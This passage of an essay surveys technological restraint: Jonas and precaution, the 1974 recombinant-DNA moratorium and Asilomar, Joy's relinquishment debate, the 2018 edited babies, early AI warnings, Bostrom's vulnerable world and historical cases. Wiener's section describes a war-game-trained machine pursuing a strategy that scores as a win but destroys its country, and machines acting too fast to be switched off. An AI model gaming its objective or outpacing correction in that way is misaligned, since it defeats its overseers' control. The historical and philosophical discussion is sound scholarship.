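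The standard objection goes back to David Hume, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, who noticed that writers slip from saying what is the case to saying what ought to be. Jonas does this when he goes from saying that purposes exist to saying that they are good. The bacterium that causes cholera also acts to preserve itself, but doctors do no wrong by killing it. Its life could matter to it, if anything can matter to a bacterium, without giving anyone else a duty to preserve it.

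Jonas replies that his critics also rely on an unproved assumption. He argues that they can separate facts from values so cleanly only because they have borrowed from natural science a picture of nature that already excludes values. Farrell (2010), in *Deriving "Ought" from "Is"*, also defends the attempt to derive values from facts, as part of a revival of ethical theories based on purpose. But even if the critics' assumption is unproved, that does not establish Jonas's. He seems to have known this. Dinneen points to an endnote where Jonas admits that his claim about purpose "exploits a spontaneous preference for one of two logically possible alternatives".

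His other argument needs much less theory. He points to a newborn baby, "whose mere breathing" puts a duty on everyone nearby to look after it, as one case in which a fact and a duty coincide. Parents do not have to deduce this duty from a principle. The baby has done nothing for them in return, so their duty to it is a good model for duties to future people, who can do nothing for anyone alive today.

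The example is persuasive about babies. Someone who saw an abandoned infant and asked for a reason to help would seem to have missed something, though Hume could answer that the duty comes from human sympathy and not from the infant's breathing. The example is less persuasive about future generations, because the infant already exists, and a duty to feed one's children doesn't imply a duty to have them. Jonas grants that nothing could have commanded the creation of human beings, but insists that once they exist, they are committed to continuing.

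Most of Jonas's practical advice can be defended without the biology. Destroying humanity would kill everyone alive, which almost any moral theory condemns, and most parents want the world to remain habitable for their grandchildren. *La Última Frontera de La Filosofía* (2025) keeps Jonas's obligation to future people but draws on the British philosopher Derek Parfit for rigorous ways of thinking about it.

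The absolute form of the duty is harder to defend. Jonas holds that humanity ought to continue even if unhappiness always outweighs happiness, and that individuals may sometimes have a right to suicide but humanity never does. If everyone on earth freely decided to have no more children, they would kill nobody and break no promise. To call their decision wrong, Jonas needs his claim that human existence is good whatever it is like. Without that claim, the survival of humanity may still matter a great deal, but people would have to weigh it against other things, which would bring back expected-value reasoning.

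### Sunstein's objection to precaution

Dinneen says scholars generally accept that Jonas laid the theoretical foundation for the precautionary principle, although he never used the phrase. Governments adopted a weak version of the principle in the 1992 Rio Declaration, agreeing that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. Strong versions require those whose activities might cause harm to prove that the activities are safe.

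The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003) that strong versions of the principle are "literally paralyzing", because every step, including inaction, creates some risk. An earlier statement of the argument, the Cato Institute's *Paralyzing Principle*, uses the example of arsenic in American drinking water. In the worst case, the existing limit might have caused more than 100 deaths a year, which seems to call for a stricter one. But a stricter limit makes water more expensive, and it could also cause deaths if some families turned to untested wells to save money, so a principle that forbids every risky step would forbid both limits.

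Sachs, in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, replies that the principle does not require removing all risk or ignore trade-offs. It makes firms research the dangers of their products before anyone is harmed. This defends the principle well as a rule about who must produce evidence, but it leaves open what a regulator should do when the evidence shows dangers on both sides.

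Jonas could also reply that his prohibition covers only threats to the existence and essence of humanity. Neither arsenic limit threatens those, so officials could choose between them by counting lives. But the objection still applies when either choice might end humanity. The table above put the risk of not releasing the microbe at zero, but humanity might be slightly more likely to starve without it. If Jonas's rule covers any conceivable chance of extinction, it forbids both options, as Sunstein would predict. If it covers only serious chances, someone has to estimate them and decide how large is too large, and the rule includes no threshold. His exception for averting the greatest evil helps when one danger is plainly worse, but officials would have to compare the dangers to find that out, and his rule was supposed to make such comparisons unnecessary.

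Jonas's rule still works in the cases that concerned him most, where a technology offers an improvement that people can live without but carries a serious risk of irreversible disaster.

### Tyranny and the noble lie

Jonas did not trust liberal democracies to accept the austerity he thought necessary. He considered whether a crisis might call for a "well-intentioned, well-informed tyranny possessed of the right insights", and he admired Marxist governments' ability to inspire sacrifice. He even discussed Plato's "noble lie", a myth that rulers tell citizens for the good of the city. Critics including Richard Wolin and Kerry Whiteside have drawn attention to these passages, and Whiteside concludes that Jonas's reasoning leads to rule by ecological authoritarians.

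Dinneen answers that the talk of tyranny is itself an exercise in the heuristics of fear. On this reading, Jonas describes a grim future government so that people will cut back voluntarily and never need it. This has some support, since Jonas wanted change to come "freely if possible, compelled if necessary" and hoped that the truth might inspire most people without any lie. But the same phrase accepts compulsion, and his threat of tyranny works as a warning only if he might mean it.

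Chernilo reads Jonas as favouring a benevolent technocracy as a lesser evil, and thinks Jonas was wrongly impressed by how efficiently socialist planners used resources. When Jonas's book appeared, Soviet planners, who did not have to answer to future voters or to the Aral Sea's fishermen, were already draining the sea to irrigate cotton.

Tyranny is also hard to reconcile with Jonas's own imperative, which calls for preserving genuine human life, not mere survival. If being human includes taking responsibility freely, a government that forces or tricks people into restraint damages part of what it is trying to save. Marianna Gensabella Furnari, whom Dinneen cites, calls the noble lie self-contradictory for this reason. Jonas also needed a way to keep the tyrant well-intentioned, something Seneca had failed to do with Nero.

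## Moratoria and relinquishment in biotechnology, 1974 to 2018

Jonas feared that only a tyrant might be able to make people hold back. In 1974, five years before his book appeared, eleven American scientists asked biologists everywhere to stop two kinds of experiment, although they had no power to punish anyone who refused.

Biologists had just learned to make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms. They could attach a foreign gene to a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria copy and pass to one another, and put the plasmid into a bacterium. They usually used *E. coli*, which lives in the human gut.

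### The Berg letter

Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a monkey tumour virus into *E. coli*. In 1971 he lectured on his research at a summer school in Sicily, and *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* quotes him recalling about eighty people drinking beer until midnight and arguing about the hazards of genetic engineering. Other biologists warned him that the bacteria might carry the virus's genes into people, and he postponed the experiment. But his decision bound nobody else, and by 1974 several groups were planning similar work.

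In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, usually called the Berg letter, Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues (1974) asked scientists to defer two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. The other would link DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself in bacteria, which might spread cancer. They admitted they were judging "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that scientists might have to abandon some worthwhile research.

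The halt was to last until scientists had better evaluated the hazards or found ways to stop the molecules from spreading. The letter also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the American government's medical research agency, to set up a committee on the dangers, and called for an international meeting early the next year. These steps gave scientists a way to work toward ending the moratorium. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* records that many scientists protested the moratorium but everyone observed it.

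The moratorium was easier to comply with than Szilard's pact had been in 1939. The French physicists had doubted a plan that seemed to come from two refugees, whereas the Berg letter had the backing of the National Academy of Sciences. According to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who had developed the main method, also chose to sign it. Few laboratories could yet do the experiments, and most depended on public grants. A biologist who cheated would have gained little, because the reward for a discovery was credit, and claiming it meant publishing proof of having broken the moratorium.

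The halt also required little sacrifice, because it covered a narrow range of work for about seven months and no company yet had a product to lose. Two years later Boyer helped found Genentech, a company built on recombinant DNA, and anyone making a similar request would then have had to persuade investors.

The moratorium was universal only among scientists who published their work. Imperiale and Casadevall (2025), in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*, discuss the biologists' effort alongside the Biological Weapons Convention, a treaty between states that took effect in March 1975. The Soviet Union joined the treaty but secretly enlarged its weapons programme, whose scientists later engineered dangerous bacteria to resist antibiotics. This work resembled the first type of experiment in the Berg letter, and the scientists doing it did not want public credit.

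### Asilomar

The international meeting took place from 24 to 27 February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*, by Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, records 155 participants, including 21 from the news media. The organisers invited mainly people who were doing or considering such research or had special knowledge of its hazards. Lawyers at the meeting warned the biologists that they could be liable if a modified organism hurt someone. On the last day the participants debated a draft statement section by section and voted by a show of hands.

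They agreed that most of the research should resume, with precautions that matched the estimated risk of each experiment. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975), in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, describe four levels of containment and a group of experiments that nobody should yet attempt:

| Level | Main precautions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Lab coats; no eating, drinking or smoking | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature |
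| Low | No pipetting by mouth; staff-only access | Most DNA from cold-blooded animals |
| Moderate | Gloves; air pressure that keeps germs in; weakened microbes | DNA from mammals, birds and animal viruses |
| High | Air locks; showers on leaving; treated waste; rigorously tested microbes | Extending the drug resistance of the more virulent human pathogens |
| Deferred | None thought adequate | DNA from highly dangerous pathogens; toxin genes |

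The meeting's best idea was to breed weakened strains of *E. coli* that would hardly survive outside a laboratory. If a microbe has a 1 in 1,000 chance of escaping and a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of surviving outside, the chance of both is 1 in a billion, provided that the two failures are independent. They would not be independent if one careless technician both used the wrong strain and spilled it, which is why the statement stressed training so heavily.

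The organisers left biological weapons and the genetic alteration of human beings off the programme. This made agreement easier, but many people outside the field worried most about those uses. The participants also never discussed the fifth section of the draft, which seems to have concerned how to monitor compliance. Berg and colleagues dropped that section from the final statement and attached an outline of their own.

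At Asilomar, as in Bacon's Salomon's House, experts decided which experiments were safe enough, although at Asilomar reporters were in the room. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, objected to leaving the decision to experts and halted the riskier work at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology while a board of residents studied the question. The board let the research go ahead with some extra safeguards, which suggests that Protagoras's division of labour can work even for a very technical subject.

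The NIH based its 1976 guidelines on the Asilomar rules and began relaxing them within three years. Researchers tested one of the main fears by exposing mice to bacteria that carried the DNA of a mouse tumour virus, and found the bacteria far less infectious than the virus. Biologists have since done an enormous number of recombinant DNA experiments without causing any known epidemic. James Watson soon regretted signing the Berg letter.

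The fears were therefore probably exaggerated. That does not make the moratorium a mistake, since the signatories could not have known this in 1974 and the halt delayed their work by only months. Berg and colleagues had said in 1975 that many of the hazards might prove smaller or less likely than they suspected. The biologists loosened the rules in stages and watched what happened, which largely let them find out whether their warning had been needed. They could do this because a mistake at any one stage would probably have been small. Later surveys have treated Asilomar as a precedent for technologies where it is much less clear that a mistake would be small.

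### Joy's case for relinquishment

Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, wanted people to relinquish the most dangerous research, rather than just pause it, by limiting their pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) argues that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology (the engineering of matter at the scale of molecules) threaten to make humans "an endangered species". He dates his unease to 1998, when he met the inventor Ray Kurzweil.

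The Register's *Sun scientist Joy on the future that doesn't need us* (2000) identifies destructive self-replication as Joy's main concern. Unlike a bomb, which explodes once, a device that copies itself can keep spreading after its maker loses control of it. For example, a machine weighing a trillionth of a gram that copied itself every hour would produce about a gram of machines in 40 hours. If material and energy lasted, there would be more than a million tonnes after another 40 hours, so an engineer who noticed the problem at one gram would have very little time to act.

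Joy also thought that small groups, or even individuals, would be able to use these technologies. An atomic bomb requires rare materials and a large industrial effort, whereas an engineered plague might mainly require knowledge. Suppose that anyone with this power has a one in a million chance each year of using it for mass murder. If ten governments have it, the yearly chance that at least one does so is about 1 in 100,000. If ten million people have it, the chance is above 99.99 per cent. Deterrence would not help much, because some of these people would not mind dying.

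This is a good argument for keeping such powers rare, but it also shows why relinquishment would be hard to enforce. If ten million people could build the weapon, all of them would have to refrain, whereas Berg had needed the cooperation of only a few laboratories. Joy hoped for inspections like those proposed for biological weapons, together with an ethical oath for scientists and protection for those who reported violations. His proposal would work best early, while the research still required expensive equipment, but the evidence of danger is also weakest then.

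### Society, inevitability and the freedom to innovate

In their chapter of *The Invisible Future*, John Seely Brown, the chief scientist of Xerox, and the historian Paul Duguid argue that Joy forecasts a technology's path as if governments, courts, markets and protest movements would not change it. Genetically modified food, for instance, had seemed unstoppable until European shoppers and campaigners turned against it. Brown and Duguid also say Joy is clearly no Luddite, and point out that Albert Einstein and Robert Oppenheimer warned about nuclear technology too.

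This is a strong reply to anyone who treats disaster as the natural result of current research. But the pressures Brown and Duguid describe include the kind of restraint Joy was asking for, so his essay might be one of them. These pressures also work better against a company that sells food than against a small group that sells nothing and hides its work.

In *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) argues that the development of these technologies is inevitable and calls for ethical guidelines and responsible oversight. He thinks a broad ban would require a totalitarian state and would drive the work underground, where the least responsible people would do it. But he accepts narrow relinquishment, such as a rule against building machines that can replicate themselves in the natural environment, so his disagreement with Joy is partly about how much to give up.

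Kurzweil took some comfort from computer viruses, which also copy themselves and which programmers have kept more or less under control with defensive software. Mozi had shown the king of Chu a defence of the same general kind. But the owner of an infected computer can wipe it and restore the files, whereas nobody can revive a person who has died of an engineered disease. Defenders would also have less time to respond to a replicator that doubles every hour than they have with most computer viruses.

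The philosopher Max More criticized Joy more bluntly in *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), accusing him of ignoring earlier work on future technologies and calling Joy's thoughts about relinquishment unrealistic. A few years later More proposed the proactionary principle as a rival to the precautionary principle. It starts from the value of people's freedom to innovate and places the burden of proof on those who want to restrict that freedom. They must judge risks by the available science instead of popular fears, count the benefits that a restriction would prevent, and choose measures proportionate to the likelihood and size of the harm.

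More was right to count forgone benefits. If forbearances have consequences just as acts do, as von Wright held, whoever delays a vaccine is responsible for the people who catch the disease. His principle works less well for new technologies, because there may be no good evidence about them until someone has tried them. The Berg letter would probably have failed its standard, since the signatories had almost no data. The experiments would very likely have turned out harmless, which supports More's view, but one safe outcome is not a reason to expect another. Weighing harms by likelihood and size can also support a ban, since even a small chance of extinction counts for a lot if the loss is large enough.

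Nobody adopted the broad relinquishment Joy proposed. Self-replicating nanomachines have not appeared, but Joy was closer to the truth about the power of small groups in biology than his critics liked to admit. In 2002, researchers in New York announced that they had assembled a working poliovirus from pieces of DNA they had ordered by post.

### Sandel on giftedness and Kamm's objections

The American political philosopher Michael Sandel opposed some uses of genetic engineering even if they were perfectly safe. In *The Case against Perfection* (2007), he considers parents who want to design a taller, cleverer or more musical child. He thinks the main problem is missed by the usual objections, which are that the procedure might injure the child, that it would limit her freedom, or that only the rich could afford it. On freedom, he replies that a child who inherits her traits by chance has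 not chosen them either, and on affordability, that a government could pay for everyone's treatment.

Michael Sandel objects to parents' drive to master the mystery of birth. He thinks it is a defect of character, even if it harms nobody, because it leaves no room for seeing life as a gift. Seeing life this way means accepting that people's talents are not wholly their own doing, nor wholly theirs to use as they please. Having children teaches this better than most things, because parents cannot choose the child they get. Sandel calls the attitude this requires "openness to the unbidden", a phrase he borrows from the theologian William May. The gardener in the *Zhuangzi* similarly worried about what a machine would do to his own heart.

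Sandel also expects bad effects on society. People who know their talents are partly due to luck have a reason to share what they earn with the less lucky. If parents chose their children's genes, the successful might think they deserved everything they had, and others might blame parents for having a disabled child. These fears are reasonable, but they are about harm to other people, so they cannot show that mastery is wrong where it harms no one.

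The philosopher Frances Kamm made several objections in her essay *Is There a Problem with Enhancement?* (2005), which answered an earlier version of Sandel's argument:

- Parents may want a healthy or talented child without wanting mastery for its own sake. They want control only as a means, as a patient takes medicine for the sake of health.
- Even if a desire for mastery is a bad trait, an action that comes from it can be permissible. A man who gives to a hospital out of vanity has a fault, but he does nothing wrong by giving.
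- Nature's gifts include cancer and poisons as well as talents, so the fact that something is a gift is no reason to keep it.
- Parents who choose traits before a child exists are not rejecting anyone. They can still love whatever child arrives.

Sandel can answer part of this. He accepts medicine because he thinks it restores natural functions and so respects the gift. But this requires a clear line between restoring and improving, and vaccines make that line hard to draw because they give a healthy child a resistance she was not born with. Kamm's distinction between a bad motive and a wrong act is harder for him to answer. Given that distinction, his argument offers parents good advice about the kind of people they should be, but little support for a law.

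Kamm's own worry was that designers lack imagination. Most people have a narrow idea of what is good, so the children they designed might be good in only a few predictable ways. This gives parents a reason for restraint even if they don't see nature as a gift.

### The edited babies of 2018

By 2015 a cheap new method called CRISPR, which cuts DNA at a chosen place, had made it practical to edit human embryos. If an edited embryo becomes a person, that person's descendants can inherit the changes. That year an international summit of scientists concluded that it would be irresponsible to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo until researchers had dealt with the safety problems and there was broad agreement in society. Chinese guidelines from 2003 already forbade such pregnancies but set no criminal penalty.

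In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited. He had tried to disable a gene called *CCR5*, which most strains of HIV need to infect cells. The girls' father had HIV, but clinics could already safely prevent a father from passing the virus to his children. Wits University's *South Africa weighs the science and ethics of heritable genome editing* (2026) notes that there is no proof the attempt to protect the twins succeeded. A third edited child was born in 2019.

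He Jiankui expected praise and did not see himself as defying his profession. He released videos about the twins and presented his data at the next summit, in Hong Kong. The norm was open to his interpretation because nobody was responsible for deciding when society agreed, and an American expert report in 2017 had described conditions under which trials might be acceptable. The Berg letter had named two types of experiment, which left much less to interpretation.

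Scientists' usual way of detecting violations also failed. In 1974, a biologist who broke the moratorium would have revealed it by publishing, usually before much damage was done. He Jiankui's experiment came to light the same way, but by then the twins had been born with irreversible genetic changes. Several foreign scientists had known of his plans beforehand. Some advised him against it, but none raised the alarm publicly, and there was no obvious body for them to tell.

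The norm was more effective after the births. Scientists condemned the experiment almost unanimously, and in December 2019 a Chinese court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally. No other researcher is known to have repeated the experiment, even though many fertility clinics could carry out the technique. If unenforced norms had no effect, some of those clinics would probably have done the same. Low demand may be part of the explanation, since most couples at risk of passing on a serious disease can have healthy children by testing their embryos.

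Governments have since replaced some of these norms with law. China made implanting edited embryos a crime in 2021. Japan's parliament passed a similar law on 17 July 2026. Tuoi Tre News' *Japan enacts bill to regulate gene-edited 'designer babies'* (2026) reports that the law sets a penalty of up to ten years in prison, a fine of ten million yen, or both. Basic research remains legal, but scientists must submit their plans and wait 60 days before starting. The law had not yet come into force in early November, when 日本時事新聞 (2026), a Japanese news site, reported that the government was revising its research guidelines to match.

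The United States uses a less direct method. Since 2015 Congress has used its yearly spending laws to stop the Food and Drug Administration from considering trials that involve heritable changes to embryos. The restriction lapses unless Congress renews it. FDA Law Blog's *Riders on the Storm Part 1* finds the same restriction in the spending bill for 2027.

No country has a law that explicitly permits heritable editing, according to Wits University, though in some the legal position is unclear. South Africa's research ethics council withdrew its guidance on the subject in 2025 after scientists, lawyers and patient advocates objected, and a national meeting in October 2026 reached no decision. There is still no worldwide enforcement, and Fingerlakes1.com's *Rochester bioethicist urges rules before heritable gene editing advances* (2026) describes a proposal by Lainie Friedman Ross and Emily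 Packard Dawson for enforceable standards with credible international oversight.

The technical obstacles may be shrinking. In June 2026 The Irish Times' *Recent advances in human embryo gene editing raise more questions* reported that researchers had used a newer method on human embryos. *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe for making healthy babies* (Stein, 2026) describes a New York company, Origin Genomics, that hopes to show that the benefits of correcting disease genes in embryos outweigh the risks. This will be hard because biologists can test only a few cells of an embryo without destroying it, and the untested cells may be different. If the company succeeds, it will have met the safety condition that scientists set in 2015. The scientists also wanted society to agree, but they never said how anyone would know when it had.

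## Restraint and AI before 2025: warnings and historical case studies

The biologists of 1974 had time to call a meeting before anyone did the experiments they feared, but some early writers on computers worried that machines would act too fast for people to react.

### Wiener on machines too fast to correct

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In January 1947 The Atlantic printed a letter in which he refused to give an aircraft company's researcher a copy of a wartime paper of his that would help with guided missiles.

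Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, attacked the common belief that a machine can do only what its makers put into it, and so must stay under their control. Some draughts programs could already beat their programmers after 10 to 20 hours of play and training. Wiener accepted that people might eventually understand anything a machine did, but thought they might understand it too late, just as a driver with perfect brakes can hit a wall before he reacts.

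To stop a machine, its operators therefore need to be able to switch it off and to know in time that they should. Wiener imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum production, whose owner goes bankrupt because he learns six months late that nobody is buying the bottles. If people cannot intervene in time, he argued, they must make sure that the machine's purpose is "the purpose which we really desire". He retold a story in which a man wishes on a magic charm for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death.

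His most serious example was a machine that would learn to fight a nuclear war. It would have to learn from war games, because fighting enough real wars to train it would probably kill everyone. If the games' scoring didn't match what the country wanted, the machine might choose a strategy that counted as a win in the games but destroyed the country.

Wiener rejected the "naive assumption" that it is always better to use new powers sooner, though he did not ask anyone to stop building fast machines. His argument supports keeping them away from irreversible decisions. Rivals would find this difficult, because a weapon's speed makes it useful as well as hard to correct.

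### Weizenbaum on tasks computers should not have

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, became worried after watching people use his program ELIZA. The program, which he described in 1966, imitated a psychotherapist by picking out keywords and turning people's statements into questions. *The Limits of Computation* quotes his astonishment at how quickly users became emotionally involved with it.

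In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), Weizenbaum accepted that computers could make judicial and psychiatric decisions but said they "ought not be given such tasks". He thought they might sometimes decide correctly, but always on a basis that no human being should accept. In 1972 he had argued, more practically, that nobody is responsible for a machine's output, so nobody has grounds for challenging it. This is a good argument against machine judges, since a prisoner who appeals needs reasons to dispute.

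John McCarthy, a founder of AI research, reviewed the book harshly and saw no objection to machine psychotherapy if it cured people. Weizenbaum (1976), in *A Response to John McCarthy*, answered that lobotomy also "cures" certain disorders, but does harm in the process. He feared that patients treated by a machine would come to see themselves as mere objects, though he had no trials to support this prediction. He also denied having said that computers could never reason powerfully. He saw no limit in principle to their intelligence, but thought it would always be alien to ours in some human matters, because a computer would not grow up as a person does.

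Weizenbaum also proposed two tests for projects that scientists should refuse. The first rules out work that ought to disgust any civilised person, such as connecting an animal's brain to a computer. The second rules out work with irreversible and not entirely foreseeable side effects, such as automatic speech recognition. The education writer Stephen Downes quotes both tests and finds them weakly argued. The test of disgust is less convincing now that brain-computer interfaces help some paralysed people communicate. The second test is closer to Jonas's reasoning, but it would also have ruled out the printing press. Weizenbaum was more convincing when he warned of a specific harm, that governments would use speech recognition to eavesdrop on telephone calls.

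### Bostrom's urn

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, asked what people should do if some inventions are too dangerous for any society like ours to survive. His first answer, from 2002, was differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up the ones that protect against them.

Suppose an engineered disease will become possible in 20 years and a defence against it in 30, and that each unprotected year carries a 2 per cent chance of disaster. The chance of disaster during the ten-year gap is about 18 per cent. If researchers delay the disease by five years and speed up the defence by five, both technologies still arrive but the gap disappears. The principle therefore works even if technological determinism is true. But it requires people to know in advance which technologies are dangerous, and many, such as machines that make DNA, help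 both attackers and defenders.

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and people cannot put a ball back. He thinks humanity has avoided a black ball by luck. Nuclear weapons need material that is hard to make, but physicists did not know this in advance. If anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery, Leo Szilard could not have persuaded many colleagues to keep quiet without telling them why, which would have spread the secret.

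The hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world changes how it governs itself. By devastation Bostrom means something at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade. He describes the present world as "semi-anarchic" for three reasons:

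- States cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from carrying out crimes that almost everyone condemns.
- No institution can reliably make states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake.
- People's motives vary widely, and a few people would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom considers general relinquishment hopeless, because it would mean ending invention almost everywhere, though he favours giving up particularly dangerous lines of work. He also expects little from reducing the number of people who want mass destruction. Halving that number helps only if the whole group was large enough to cause a catastrophe and the remaining half is not. Nobody knows how many people it would take to cause one. If the number needed could lie anywhere across six powers of ten, each equally likely, the chance that it falls between half the group and the whole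 group is about 5 per cent, because a halving covers about 0.3 of a power of ten. Across three powers of ten, the chance is 10 per cent. Bostrom suggests a reduction in risk of about this size.

This leaves policing and global government. Bostrom imagines everyone wearing a "freedom tag" round the neck, with cameras and microphones that send everything they record to computers. If the software detects something suspicious, an officer watches the recording and may send the police. He estimates that monitoring everyone this way would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1 per cent of world output.

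### Power, wisdom and the cost of the cure

In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord, another Oxford philosopher, argues that humanity has become able to destroy itself while its wisdom has grown "only falteringly, if at all". Bergson and Guardini had made similar complaints, but Ord also estimated the risk. In a 2020 talk, *We Have the Power to Destroy Ourselves Without the Wisdom to Ensure*, he put the risk of humanity losing its future at about 1 per cent in the last century and one in six in this one. These are his own judgements, and he says that nobody can measure such risks precisely.

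Ord compares humanity to an adolescent who risks the rest of his life for the next few hours. He thinks humanity as a whole needs virtues such as prudence and patience. But he doesn't want people to give up technology, because he thinks that without it they would probably achieve less than 1 per cent of their potential.

Bostrom's remedy could bring about a disaster that Ord fears. Ord counts permanent tyranny as a way of losing humanity's future, and worries that a regime with cameras in every room might last long enough to develop better means of control. If wisdom has lagged behind power, the officials who run the surveillance will probably be short of wisdom too. Bostrom acknowledges that surveillance could protect despots and that a captured world government might never allow reform. He does not say whether the benefits outweigh these risks, but he warns that such systems take years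 to build, so it may be too late to start once a black ball appears.

Other critics question whether the remedy is necessary. The blog essay *on the vulnerable world hypothesis* replies that few people want to cause a global catastrophe, though a few would be enough if they had a powerful enough weapon. Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, argues that totalitarian rule turns some people into would-be destroyers, so heavy surveillance could increase the danger. He would rather have experts map possible technologies and find the black balls before anyone draws them from the urn. This would make targeted relinquishment easier, but Szilard's imagined dilemma also applies, because a map of the most dangerous inventions would be very useful to anyone looking for one.

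### Maas's list of untaken paths

These arguments matter less if nobody can hold a technology back. Matthijs Maas, a scholar of AI governance, tested whether anyone can by collecting about 160 possible cases of restraint from history. They include not only arms treaties but also decisions by laboratories, ministries, investors and customers.

In Verfassungsblog, Maas gives six causes of long delays. Some of them involve no decision to hold back, and so no restraint.

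| Cause of delay | Maas's example | Did anyone choose to hold back? |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody saw the opportunity | The flying shuttle, which came in 1733 after five thousand years of weaving | No |
| Doubt about the law | Mechanised sawmills in England, which people wrongly thought Parliament had banned | Yes, by mistake |
| Culture | Electric cars, which lost to petrol cars that buyers thought more masculine | Buyers chose a rival product |
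| Government policy | Japan's limits on firearms | Yes, though historians dispute how far |
| Political infighting | India's nuclear weapons programme | Often nobody in particular |
| Earlier technical choices | Neural networks, which lost money and attention to another kind of AI | Mostly not |

His cases of abandonment fit better. States gave up most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they began or considered. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union abandoned weapons that would have scattered radioactive dust. Edward Teller planned a bomb about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but it was never built.

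Maas argues that such lists probably undercount restraint, because people remember the weapons that armies used and forget the ones nobody built. He also thinks people explain restraint away by assuming that an abandoned technology would never have worked. Both points are fair, but he went looking for cases of restraint, so his list cannot show how common it is. His 160 cases would mean that people held back 80 per cent of the time if there were 200 comparable temptations, but less than 1 per cent of the time if there were 20,000. The list does refute the claim that people always build whatever they can as soon as they can.

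Maas was cautious about applying his findings to AI. Unilateral restraint had been easier when a technology took a long time to build, had an uncertain reward and earned nothing during development. It had also been easier when one institution controlled the work or the public disliked it. He thought these conditions were weaker or absent for AI.

### Valuable technologies that people held back

Katja Grace, who led the research group AI Impacts, argued in December 2022 that people worried about AI had been too quick to dismiss slowing it down. In her essay *Let's think about slowing down AI*, she pointed out that societies often hold back very valuable technologies. American regulators, for example, banned human trials of strep A vaccines for decades, though the bacterium kills about half a million people a year. She also questioned whether AI companies and countries were in an arms race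 they had to run, since being first to build advanced AI is worth little if it is likely to kill whoever builds it.

Her colleague Jeffrey Heninger then studied three technologies in detail. Korzekwa (2023), in *What we’ve learned so far from our technological temptations project*, summarises the results:

| Technology | Estimated cost of holding back | What held it back |
|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering, such as reflecting sunlight to cool the planet | Benefits of $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year, at a thousandth of that price | Opposition from climate scientists and activists |
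| Nuclear power | In some countries, tens of billions of dollars and thousands of lives a year | Bans and expensive safety rules |
| Human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers | For covid vaccines, a delay of perhaps more than a month and many thousands of lives | Medical ethics and review boards |

These cases show that social norms can be very powerful, especially when law supports them, but they can also depend on very few people. In 2006 Paul Crutzen, a prominent climate scientist, broke the taboo on geoengineering research by publishing a paper on it. Within two years, the number of papers on geoengineering had grown more than twentyfold.

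Restraint in deployment can also slow development. Until about 1970, nuclear plants became cheaper as engineers built more of them. Regulation and public opposition then began to reverse the trend. With fewer plants to learn from, engineers were slower to find cheaper and safer designs. Restraint in geoengineering research can have a similar effect. Opponents of experiments object that nobody has shown the method to be safe, but it is hard to show this without experiments.

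Korzekwa's biggest reason to doubt that all three cases show strong resistance to temptation is uncertainty about who stood to gain. A vaccine that arrives a month early may save thousands of lives without earning its maker much more money. Regulators had even less reason to hurry, because the public blames them for approving something harmful but seldom for blocking something good. Korzekwa expected AI's value to be easier for its makers to capture than that of nuclear power or geoengineering. He also noted that inspectors can recognise a nuclear plant under construction, whereas a data centre training a powerful AI may look like one updating a search engine.

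### Did Japan give up the gun?

Maas's list includes a 250-year ban on firearms under the Tokugawa shoguns, Japan's military rulers, which of all the entries sounds most like a great power giving up a decisive weapon. Noel Perrin, an American professor of English, made the story famous in *Giving Up the Gun* (1979).

In Perrin's account, Portuguese traders brought guns to Japan in 1543, and Japanese smiths soon copied them. In 1575 the warlord Oda Nobunaga used massed gunners to defeat the Takeda clan at Nagashino. Perrin thinks that by the end of the century Japan had more guns than any other country. The Tokugawa shoguns, who took power in 1603, concentrated gunmaking in a few places, required gunsmiths to get permission for each order, and approved few orders. Samurai went back to swords, and Japan stopped improving its guns until Western warships arrived in the 1850s.

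Perrin gives several reasons why Japan turned from guns back to swords. It had a large warrior class, whose skill counted for little against a farmer with a gun. Swords had great symbolic value, and people considered fighting with them graceful. Many Japanese distrusted foreign ideas, and the islands were hard to invade. With nuclear weapons in mind, Perrin concludes that people can choose to give up a technology.

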